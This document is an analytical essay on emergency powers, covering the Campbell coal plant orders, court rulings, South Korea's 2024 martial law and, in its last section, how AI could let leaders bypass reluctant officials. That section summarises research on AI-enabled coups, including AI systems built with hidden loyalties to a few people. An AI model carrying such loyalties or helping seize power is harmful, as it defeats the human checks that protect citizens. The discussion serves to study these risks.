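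The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, to keep it open for 90 days, and he has renewed the order each time it expired. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) justified the second order by citing a shortage of electricity and power plants in parts of the Midwest. Utility Dive reported that by the time the department defended the policy in court, similar orders covered six plants with a total capacity of about 4,300 megawatts, and the department had let none of the orders lapse. Five of the six plants burned coal.

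The department says the orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, especially during severe winter storms in January and February 2026. Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February, enough for hundreds of thousands of homes. Coal plants in the affected regions generated 25% more electricity at the peak of the storms than a year earlier.

These figures show that the coal plants were useful during the storms, but not that there would have been blackouts without them. State regulators and grid operators had approved Consumers Energy's plan to replace Campbell. According to the later court ruling, the regulators had found that the plan would more than replace the plant's electricity, at lower prices and with less pollution. The storms also do not explain why the plant had to run in spring and autumn.

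Data centres are part of the stated reason for the emergency, but the orders do not reserve any electricity for them. Campbell supplies the regional grid, so its extra power goes to homes and factories as well as data centres. AI companies may benefit indirectly from the larger supply, but coal companies gain more clearly. *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* (Plumer, 2026) reports that the growth of data centres has also led some utilities to delay closing coal plants without being ordered to. The increase in demand is therefore real, even if it does not justify every measure the administration has based on it.

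### Wind power and the charge of pretext

If the country urgently needs electricity, its government should welcome almost any source of it, but the Trump administration has tried to stop wind projects, including offshore wind farms already under construction. Diamond quotes its stated aims of a "blockade" on renewable projects and killing the American wind industry. He writes that Trump's hostility to renewable energy contributed in 2025 to the cancellation of $35 billion in clean energy investment and at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity. The cancelled wind capacity is about six times that of the six plants the department kept open, although wind turbines produce a smaller share of their maximum output than a coal plant can.

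Diamond concludes that the emergency is a way to bypass environmental laws and promote fossil fuels without asking Congress. Goitein makes a similar criticism, pointing out that the United States was already a leading exporter of oil and gas.

There is a reasonable argument for treating coal and wind differently. Grid operators need some power that does not depend on the weather, and a coal plant can run on a still winter night. This could explain why a government would keep coal plants in reserve, but not why it would block turbines that private companies want to build, since the turbines would save fuel whenever the wind blows.

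Courts have repeatedly ruled against the administration's restrictions on wind power. Five courts stopped it from halting offshore construction, despite its claim that national security was at stake. In June 2026 a judge found that renewable energy developers would probably win a case against federal restrictions on wind and solar projects (Farah, 2026, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*). In August a judge nominated by Trump ordered the Pentagon to end its freeze on wind projects (Patteson, 2026, *Trump-nominated judge orders Pentagon to end halt on wind projects*).

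The administration's treatment of wind power conflicts with its stated reason for the emergency, which is strong evidence of a pretext. Electricity demand is rising, but the administration chose measures to fit its preexisting preference for fossil fuels. It took most of its new power from Congress, which wrote the environmental laws, and from the states, which normally decide when power plants close.

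Biden's decision not to declare a climate emergency did not prevent any of this, because one president's restraint does not bind the next. Lazar and Wallace are still right that when a president uses emergency powers, the next president's use of them becomes easier to defend.

### How often presidents use emergency powers

By most measures, Trump has used emergency powers unusually often in his second term. Presidents declared an average of about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in his first eight months back in office. The pace then slowed. The Brennan Center's list shows 11 by 24 June 2026, the same number as in Biden's entire term. Nine of Trump's 11 concern tariffs, sanctions or other foreign economic measures.

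Diamond instead counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", excluding orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most economic sanctions. In one year, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any of his predecessors did in their whole time in office. If he continues at that rate, his total will be six and a half times the average for a presidential term this century.

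The measure has several weaknesses:

- It counts documents rather than emergencies, so a single emergency can produce several orders.
- It leaves out measures that agencies take on the president's instructions, as well as most National Guard deployments. Diamond therefore considers it an underestimate.
- It treats a minor order and a sweeping one alike.
- The forecast assumes that the first year is typical, although new presidents issue many orders at the start. Diamond partly answers this by leaving out the first month, and still finds Trump on course to exceed the combined total of Barack Obama, Biden and his own first term.

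Diamond works for the environmental law centre that compiled the data, and the centre opposes these policies, but the pattern agrees with the separate count of declarations. Diamond also notes that Trump's emergency orders rose sharply in 2020, during the pandemic, and that he issued them at a similar pace in 2025 with no such obvious reason.

### Why courts have become less deferential

American courts used to accept most emergency measures. In the 1970s, for example, a federal appeals court upheld import duties that President Richard Nixon had imposed under the law that preceded IEEPA. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but six justices agreed that this does not include the power to tax them. The customs agency expects to refund about $166 billion in tariffs.

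Chachko treats the tariff ruling as the clearest example of a wider change, which has affected presidents of both parties.

| Measure | President | Law the government relied on | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide ban on evictions | Biden | A public health law on the spread of disease | Supreme Court struck it down |
| Vaccination rule for large employers | Biden | Emergency powers over workplace safety | Supreme Court blocked it |
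| Cancellation of over $400 billion in student debt | Biden | The HEROES Act, passed after the 2001 attacks to help people in the armed forces | Supreme Court struck it down |
| Federal control of the National Guard in Illinois | Trump | A law for cases in which "regular forces" cannot enforce the law | Supreme Court tentatively found no authority |
| Tariffs on imports from most countries | Trump | IEEPA | Supreme Court struck them down |
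| First order to keep the Campbell plant open | Trump | Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Appeals court struck it down |

*Trump v. Illinois* arose after the president took control of the National Guard to support immigration enforcement. The case did not concern the Insurrection Act, so Trump might still try to send troops under that law. Congress restored the Act's older powers after Hurricane Katrina.

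Chachko attributes the change to how presidents have used their emergency powers. Before 2010, almost all the emergencies they declared concerned foreign threats. Of the declarations in the past fifteen years, 16 dealt at least partly with domestic matters, and 13 of those came in the last five years. Domestic measures affect American companies and states, which can afford good lawyers and have constitutional rights that a foreign sanctions target may lack. Judges are also more suspicious when a president's "emergency" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word.

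She proposes a rule she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, judges should ask whether Congress has passed a more specific law on the same subject. If it has, they should presume that the president must follow the specific law. Congress has passed several laws on tariffs, for instance, with limits and procedures that Trump avoided by using IEEPA.

Three of the six justices in the tariff majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of vast economic or political importance. Chachko considers this a poor test for emergencies because nearly every serious emergency measure is important, and Congress deliberately writes emergency laws in vague terms because it cannot foresee every danger. Applying the doctrine strictly could block a necessary response to a real disaster.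 Her own rule would leave broad powers available where Congress had not legislated for the situation.

These rulings are evidence against Posner and Vermeule's expectation that judges will defer in an emergency, but they do not refute it, because most of the measures had little to do with a sudden danger. The eviction bans and the vaccination rule did respond to a deadly pandemic, but the Supreme Court ruled on them more than a year after it began. Judges might still defer to a president in the first days after a hurricane or a major attack.

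### What the rulings cannot reach

Courts often refuse to review a declaration of emergency because they consider it a political question for the elected branches. After the Supreme Court rejected Trump's tariffs in February 2026, he ended them but kept the emergency he had declared over trade deficits, and he renewed it the following month.

A group of states is trying to challenge the energy emergency directly. In October 2026 a federal judge was considering the government's request to dismiss their case. According to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*, the judge described a wider dilemma about how courts should handle one presidential order that "sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions". Challenging each decision separately would take the states years and a great deal of money.

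Some powers also require only a declared emergency, as with Trump's waiver under the Defense Production Act, so a court that cannot question the declaration has no other limit to enforce. Diamond suggests that judges should examine the government's real reasons more closely when a president repeatedly declares doubtful emergencies. The Supreme Court set a precedent in Trump's first term, when it found that the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext. But such rulings are rare because judges normally presume that officials are telling the truth.

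The Campbell case shows that a government can achieve a lot while losing in court. On 11 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled unanimously that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard described section 202(c) as "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for situations that require immediate federal action. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reports that the court warned the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions".

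But the ruling covered only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. Five more had followed, so Consumers Energy kept the plant running. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that complying with the orders had cost the company $259 million by the end of June and more than $300 million by November. Electricity customers across the Midwest will probably pay most of it.

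On 13 November, Wright issued a seventh order. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that the department disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The department continued to rely on a broad view of its powers that three judges had just rejected, although it is entitled to seek a rehearing and the judges had not ruled on this particular order. Environmental groups said they were considering their legal options. The new order runs until 12 February 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026), and the department can then issue an eighth unless a court intervenes.

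## South Korea's martial law of December 2024

The Campbell coal plant kept running after the government lost in court because its owner obeyed each new order, but in South Korea many soldiers and officials carried out President Yoon Suk Yeol's emergency orders slowly, partly or not at all. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law, under which the army takes over some powers of civilian government. He sent troops to the National Assembly, the country's parliament, but its members met anyway and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours in all.

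South Korea's martial law shows how much a seizure of power can depend on the people who have to carry it out, though no ecological emergency prompted the declaration.

### The reasons Yoon gave

The opposition Democratic Party had kept its Assembly majority in the April 2024 election. In a televised address, Yoon accused the party of paralysing the government by impeaching officials and blocking his budget, and warned of "anti-state" forces that sympathised with North Korea. He later also cited suspected election fraud.

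The Constitutional Court rejected all these reasons when it removed him from office in April 2025. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict that acting Chief Justice Moon Hyung-bae read out, the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachments since Yoon took office, but only two impeachment trials were under way when he declared martial law. The Assembly had not yet voted on the new budget, and the old one was still in force. The Court accepted that the opposition had used impeachment unusually often and was partly to blame for the deadlock, but it said Yoon could have responded by ordinary constitutional means.

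Yoon also argued that he had only meant to warn the public. The Court replied that the law does not allow martial law as a warning. The South Korean judge Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that martial law requires an actual crisis that the police cannot manage alone, so a president's belief that a crisis exists is not enough.

On 4 December 2026 an appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Observers usually have to infer a pretext from a leader's conduct, but in this case a court examined the plan.

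### The night of 3 December

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:17 | Yoon meets ministers for five minutes, and most strongly object |
| 22:27 | He declares martial law on television |
| 23:04 | Police are blocking all entrances to the Assembly |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander issues a decree, backdated to 23:00 |
| 23:50 | Army helicopters approach the Assembly grounds |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
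| 00:48 | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 04:30 | The cabinet formally ends it |

The decree banned strikes, demonstrations and all political activity, including sessions of the Assembly. It put the media under military control and let the authorities arrest violators without a warrant. It also ordered trainee doctors who had left their jobs in a dispute with the government to return within 48 hours. The order to the doctors, like some of Hungary's emergency decrees, was unrelated to the stated danger.

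The army deployed about 1,580 troops, 107 vehicles and 12 Black Hawk helicopters, with more than 9,000 rounds of live ammunition, according to a defence ministry report that an opposition legislator obtained. Some of the troops went to the National Election Commission, where they took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems without a warrant.

### The vote that ended martial law

A South Korean president can declare martial law without the Assembly's consent, but the cabinet must first deliberate on it, and the prime minister and relevant ministers must sign the declaration. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had met neither requirement. The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. He cannot veto that demand, whereas an American president can veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency. The Assembly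 had 300 members, so 151 votes were needed to end martial law.

The rule worked only because enough members could reach the chamber. With 40 fewer, the vote would have failed. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the army's special warfare commander that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and ordered him to break down the doors and drag everyone out. In 2017 a military security agency had already secretly drawn up plans to detain legislators so that they could not vote to lift martial law. Prosecutors said that Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, consulted documents from that time when he drafted the decree.

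The 190 votes came from 172 opposition members and 18 members of Yoon's People Power Party. Many others from his party stayed away. Its leader had called them to the Assembly, but its floor leader told them to gather at party headquarters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. The opposition had enough votes on its own, but the 18 votes from Yoon's party made it harder to dismiss the result as partisan.

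Yoon took more than three hours to accept the vote, whereas the troops began to leave the Assembly within ten minutes.

### Soldiers and police who held back

The Capital Defense Command, which controls restricted airspace over Seoul, caused the first delay. From 22:48 it repeatedly refused to let the helicopters through because nobody had told it their purpose, and it gave permission only at 23:31. The Command was probably following ordinary procedure rather than acting in defiance, but the delay gave legislators another 43 minutes to reach the building before the troops landed.

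The most important refusal came from the special warfare commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun. He said afterwards that he had thought the order to drag out legislators was clearly illegal and had told his troops not to enter the chamber. He had also forbidden officers to give live ammunition to individual soldiers. A brigade commander, Lee Sang-hyun, confirmed the ammunition restriction and said he had received orders to remove the legislators.

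Kwak had reason to present himself in a good light, because by his own account he had known of the plan for two days, and he still sent his troops to the Assembly. His refusal was also only one of several obstacles. Assembly staff had barricaded the chamber with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, and the order to break in came just as the session was starting.

Many soldiers learned of martial law from the news. Some had heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious. Several later said they had deliberately carried out their orders slowly. Troops heading to an election commission training centre stopped at motorway rest areas. According to an opposition legislator, some of them ate noodles in a convenience store because they thought the operation was illegal. He also reported that a general had assaulted a major who questioned the orders, so refusing carried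 a risk.

The plan to arrest Yoon's opponents failed early. Kim told the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Yeo asked the civilian intelligence service and the police for help. The intelligence service's deputy director, Hong Jang-won, testified that Yoon personally phoned him and told him to help. Hong refused, and Yoon dismissed him.

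The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he ignored Yeo's request because tracking people's locations was illegal and arrests required a warrant. But Cho did obey another unlawful order. After Yoon had phoned him six times, Cho ordered a full blockade of the Assembly, and some members never got in.

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". It added that this did not make Yoon's own conduct any less serious.

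"Passive" is a fair description, since few people openly disobeyed. Nobody knows how many held back, or how many did so on principle. A soldier may move slowly out of confusion, fear of prosecution or opposition to an order, and those who later explained their actions already knew that the attempt had failed.

A president can replace or ignore a few advisers who object, but he cannot do the same with hundreds of soldiers in the middle of an operation. When Yoon raised martial law over dinner in March 2024, his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, and his intelligence chief opposed it. Yoon later moved Shin to another post and gave the ministry to Kim, who supported the plan. Ministers also objected on the night of the declaration, but they did not stop him.

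### Citizens and live video

Citizens who came to the Assembly helped legislators get past the police and over the walls. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his journey to the Assembly on YouTube, called on people to join him and filmed himself climbing a fence. About 70,000 people were watching live at one point. A news site broadcast a party spokeswoman grabbing a soldier's rifle. The soldier briefly pointed it at her, then walked away.

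Live video brought people to the building while lawmakers could still vote. It probably also restrained the soldiers, who could see that any violence would be filmed, though this is hard to prove.

The government did little to stop the broadcasts. The decree placing the media under military control came almost an hour after Yoon's announcement, and the authorities did not shut down the internet or phone networks. Prosecutors said Yoon had ordered his interior minister to have electricity and water cut off at four news organisations critical of him and a polling company. The request went through the police and fire services, but nobody carried it out.

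Many South Koreans also recognised the danger immediately because earlier rulers had used martial law to suppress dissent. The most notorious case was in the city of Gwangju in 1980, when the army killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. People elsewhere might have waited to see what the government did next.

### Where the plan needed many people

Yoon declared martial law almost alone by ignoring the rules that required his ministers' involvement, but nearly every later step needed other people.

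| Step | Whose cooperation it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declare martial law | By law, the cabinet; in practice, a few aides | Yoon went ahead despite his ministers' objections and without the required signatures |
| Seal off the Assembly | Police at every entrance | Some members never got in, but 190 did |
| Fly in troops | Airspace controllers and pilots | Controllers delayed the flights by 43 minutes |
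| Clear the chamber | Commanders and soldiers | Kwak told his troops not to enter |
| Find and arrest opponents | Intelligence officers and police | Hong refused, and Cho says he ignored the request |
| Seize election computers | Several military units | Troops entered the headquarters, but others delayed on the way |
| Silence critical media | Police and fire services | Nobody cut off electricity or water |

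Clearing a chamber takes many soldiers who are willing to use force, whereas a few officers with access to phone data can locate 14 people. AI could take over the work of locating them from reluctant staff.

Secrecy made it harder for Yoon to get cooperation. Prosecutors said that he had discussed martial law with Kim, Yeo and others about ten times since March, so he had months to prepare. Telling more people would have risked a leak, but because he told so few, the airspace controllers did not expect the helicopters and many soldiers did not know why they were there.

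### Verdicts and new rules

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024 with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously the following April, and Lee Jae-myung won the election in June. In February 2026 a criminal court convicted Yoon of insurrection. It held that a constitutional power gives no immunity to a president who uses it to paralyse parliament by force, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains.

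| Defendant | Position in December 2024 | Sentence as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life for insurrection, under appeal; 23 years over the drone flights; 7 years for obstruction of justice, final |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years for insurrection at first instance; 23 years over the drone flights |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years at first instance |
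| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years at first instance |
| Mok Hyun-tae | Head of the Assembly's security guard | 3 years at first instance |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 15 years, overturned; the case is back before the High Court |

Prosecutors want the appeals court to sentence Yoon to death. It will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). The trial court gave him a life sentence, partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. Yoon therefore benefited from restraint that Kwak, at least, had shown by disobeying him.

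In its February judgment, the court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of the unconstitutional aim and agreed to it. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned Han's conviction by nine votes to three for lack of proof that he had intended to help Yoon, as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. These rulings protect people who did not understand what they were part of, but officials can see from the police chiefs' sentences that obeying a president is no defence if they do understand.

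The Assembly also tightened the Martial Law Act in July 2025. Troops and police may no longer enter the Assembly under martial law without the speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* reports that the amended law also bans anyone from obstructing members or staff, lets detained members attend a vote on lifting martial law, and requires the government to send the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting. Another ban might not have stopped Yoon, who had already broken the constitution by blocking the Assembly, but a clear rule gives soldiers and police officers a simpler reason to refuse such orders.

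A stronger reform failed in May 2026. The constitutional amendment would have ended martial law unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. This would have stopped a president from prolonging martial law by keeping legislators from meeting, which is possible under the present rule. The amendment needed 191 votes, but the People Power Party boycotted the first vote and blocked a second with a filibuster. On the second anniversary of the declaration, Lee again promised to add safeguards to the constitution, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

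### Why a slower seizure of power would be harder to stop

Yoon's attempt was unusually easy to recognise. He announced it on television and sent armed men to break into parliament, so everyone involved knew within hours that they faced a serious choice. Hungary's government, by contrast, expanded its power over six years through more than a thousand decrees. Most of them required officials only to apply a published rule, such as a new tax rate or a different procedure for public hearings, and few gave anyone an obvious moment to refuse.

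Yoon also had no real disaster to cite. After a severe flood, troops might already be in the capital for good reasons, and most residents would welcome them. Blocked roads could keep legislators from reaching the vote even if the police did nothing to stop them. A soldier ordered to close off a building would also find it much harder to tell whether the order was part of the rescue.

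## What AI could add to a government's power in an emergency

President Yoon needed hundreds of people to carry out his plan, and enough of them held back that parliament could vote. Two works from 2025 argue that AI will make leaders less dependent on such people.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, expects AI to strengthen American presidents even if they stay within the law. He argues that the real limit on presidents has been practical, because one person cannot direct nearly three million federal employees, who can delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. He thinks AI tools that exist today or will within a few years can remove that limit.

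*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about illegal seizures of power aided by AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. Leaders could escape that need by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build the AI could also give it hidden loyalties, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

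Neither work is about storms or droughts. Rozenshtein writes about AI-enabled attacks on power grids, banks and water plants. He fears such attacks would never stop, whereas past emergencies were rare and eventually ended. A fire season that returns every year would raise the same problem.

Both works are forecasts, and Rozenshtein illustrates his with invented scenes. He expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing so by 2026, so doubts about the technology are a weak objection to his forecast. It is less certain that governments can turn these abilities into power.

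### Cheaper monitoring

Governments used to need many people to watch a population. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to analyse video, in which 20 people can now do work that once took 2,000. He also cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 60 billion images.

AI can also pick out details that older systems ignored. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) warns of this with an invented example, in which a woman is driving to a protest in central Chicago when a licence plate camera reads the pro-immigration sticker on her bumper and sends an automatic alert.

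A rough calculation illustrates how much labour automation could save, though its assumptions are invented and it does not describe any real system. It starts with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which in 1989 had about 91,000 full-time employees and around 189,000 informants. The country had roughly 16.4 million people, so there was about one employee or informant for every 59 residents.

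Suppose that a government today wanted to watch a population of the same size, and that cameras, phone records and messages already fed into one system. Each day the software flags some residents for a closer look. Analysts review the flags, working seven hours a day for 220 days a year. If the software flags one resident in 1,000 and each review takes 15 minutes, the number of analysts is:

16,400,000 × 0.001 × 0.25 hours ÷ 7 hours × (365 ÷ 220) ≈ 970

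The last term allows for weekends and holidays, since the system runs every day. Other assumptions give much larger numbers.

| Residents flagged each day | Time per review | Analysts needed | Residents per analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 minutes | 970 | 16,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 minutes | 9,700 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour | 38,900 | 420 |

Even the highest figure is less than half of the Stasi's full-time staff, but the comparison overstates how well the software could replace people. Stasi employees also spied abroad, checked passports and guarded officials, and informants heard what people said in private. The calculation also leaves out the engineers who run the system and the officers who act on its alerts.

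The weakest point of automated monitoring is accuracy. Rozenshtein says the best facial recognition is more than 99.9% accurate, but recognising a face is much easier than predicting who will organise a protest. If one resident in 10,000, or 1,640 people, were a real organiser, and the software flagged all of them among 16,400 people in a day, nine out of ten flags would still be wrong. A government that cares about evidence would find this wasteful, but it might not bother one that only wants people to be afraid.

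### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI surveillance strengthens a government. It examines whether local unrest in China led the police to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases then reduced unrest.

"AI-tocracy" combines two large sets of records. The first covers 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts, and comes from a database that extracts events from news reports. The second consists of 28,023 contracts, selected from almost three million government contracts, in which police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people.

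The first comparison is between prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher than usual, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

However, something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers counted only the unrest that weather helped to predict. Thunder or heavy rain can determine whether a protest takes place on a given day, but it has no obvious direct connection with police budgets. The effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

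Measuring whether the AI worked is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

Unrest(i,t) = α(t) + γ(i) + β₁·AI(i,t−1) + β₂·Weather(i,t) + β₃·Weather(i,t)·AI(i,t−1) + controls + error

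Here *i* is the prefecture and *t* is the quarter. AI is the stock of facial recognition contracts that security bodies had already signed, and Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. α(t) controls for nationwide shocks, and γ(i) controls for the permanent features of each prefecture. If AI suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative.

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one unit of favourable weather raised unrest by an estimated 0.92 standard deviations (β₂). Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was 0.69, a quarter less (β₃ = −0.23). The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect.

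Two checks support the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies did not significantly reduce unrest, so the finding does not simply reflect modern or competent local government. Past unrest also did not change the effect of the weather.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error around the main estimate that runs from almost no reduction to about half. Prefectures did not get AI at random, so those that bought more may also have become stricter in ways the data don't show. The news database also counts only unrest that was reported. The patterns were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, but this only partly addresses the problem.

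Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data also end before November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. Facial recognition may make small protests rarer without preventing a sudden wave of large ones.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that extreme weather can provoke unrest through hardship and poor government responses, but their method mostly uses ordinary variation in thunder, rain and visibility on days when there was also unrest elsewhere. Weather alone did not predict purchases of AI, so the study does not show that police buy facial recognition after floods.

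*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four researchers, finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincide with a decline in the quality of the importing countries' institutions, but that does not show which causes which. No comparable study has yet tested whether police AI reduces protest in a democracy.

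### Enforcement with fewer people

In China, police departments that bought facial recognition hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is rare evidence that AI replaces some of the people a government relies on to keep order.

Rozenshtein expects AI to let a president enforce every law against everyone. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials would concentrate on serious cases and ignore most minor ones. If software detected every violation, the government would punish far more people under the same laws than Congress intended. He imagines a system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically opens a case against each one. A president could claim a duty to do this, because the Constitution requires presidents to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

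Finding an offender is only the first step. If one alert in ten in the Stasi-sized illustration led to a four-hour visit by two officers, the visits would take about 3,100 officers, more than three times the number of analysts (970). Arrests would also require cells, lawyers and judges. Automated monitoring could therefore leave a government with a long list of suspects and too few people to deal with them.

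Enforcement takes much less effort when the penalty is digital. Officials in Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than a thousand bank depositors by turning their health codes red. In a drought or heatwave, a government might cut off electricity through smart meters or automatically fine drivers who break a travel ban. These could be reasonable ways to share scarce resources, but a government could also use them selectively against critics.

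Davidson and colleagues also consider military robots that would make soldiers unnecessary, which would remove the obstacle that stopped Yoon's troops at the doors of the chamber. Rozenshtein cites autonomous aircraft that can already win a mock dogfight, but such aircraft cannot clear a parliament. For now, AI can do far more to find opponents than to physically remove them.

### Central direction of officials

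Rozenshtein considers control over officials the most dramatic of the mechanisms he describes. Presidents now form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leave the rest to subordinates. He imagines training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then using it to check every memo and draft rule in the government. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels.

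Rozenshtein's real example is much more modest. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. DOGE later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could look for dissent in every message that officials write at work, where they have little legal privacy.

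O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, connect this to unlawful orders. Human subordinates, whose incentives differ from the president's, sometimes resist such orders. The paper suggests that American checks and balances may tacitly assume that humans, rather than AI, will always be the ones carrying out orders.

But sorting emails is much easier than controlling a government. A model of a president's preferences would often produce guesses, and officials would soon learn to word memos so that they passed. Instructions to a machine may also leave better evidence than a phone call. Prosecutors in Seoul had to reconstruct Yoon's orders partly from the memories of officers who had reasons to protect themselves.

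AI systems could also refuse illegal orders. Rozenshtein discusses "law-following AI", which would have legal limits built into the model. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier, but developers would first have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means, and the government could still choose a model without those limits.

Another reason to doubt that central control would help in a disaster is that officials near a flood often know which roads are open and which residents need a boat. A model that made them follow the president's preferences could slow the rescue, although one that gave them better information could speed it up. Rozenshtein himself wants governments to use AI, because he expects it to speed up services and reduce bias.

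### Decisions faster than courts or legislatures can review

In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects it within 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from the television news.

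The law professor Ashley Deeks calls military AI a "double black box" because the government classifies its details and even its designers cannot fully explain its decisions. A committee that obtained the classified files might still not learn why a system acted as it did.

This mechanism fits cyberattacks much better than ecological emergencies. Few decisions in a drought have to be made within a second, and even in a wildfire officials have minutes or hours to decide. Governments can also outpace the courts without AI. Judges took more than 15 months to strike down the first order that kept the Campbell coal plant running, and officials had written that order in the ordinary way.

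AI may add more to a government's power by increasing the number of emergency decisions than by speeding them up. The states challenging Trump's energy emergency already face hundreds of agency decisions, and AI could help a small office produce thousands. Opponents could also use AI to draft their challenges, but judges would still have to decide them.

Rozenshtein's claim that courts defer almost automatically in emergencies has also weakened since his lecture. One of his examples was Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected four months later.

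### Data and models that outlast the crisis

Rozenshtein expects the danger from a cyberattack to pass within perhaps 48 hours, but the surveillance to remain and become the basis for the next response. Evidence from the pandemic is mixed. Norway and Singapore eventually deleted their contact-tracing data, but Israel kept the much larger database that had made its tracking possible.

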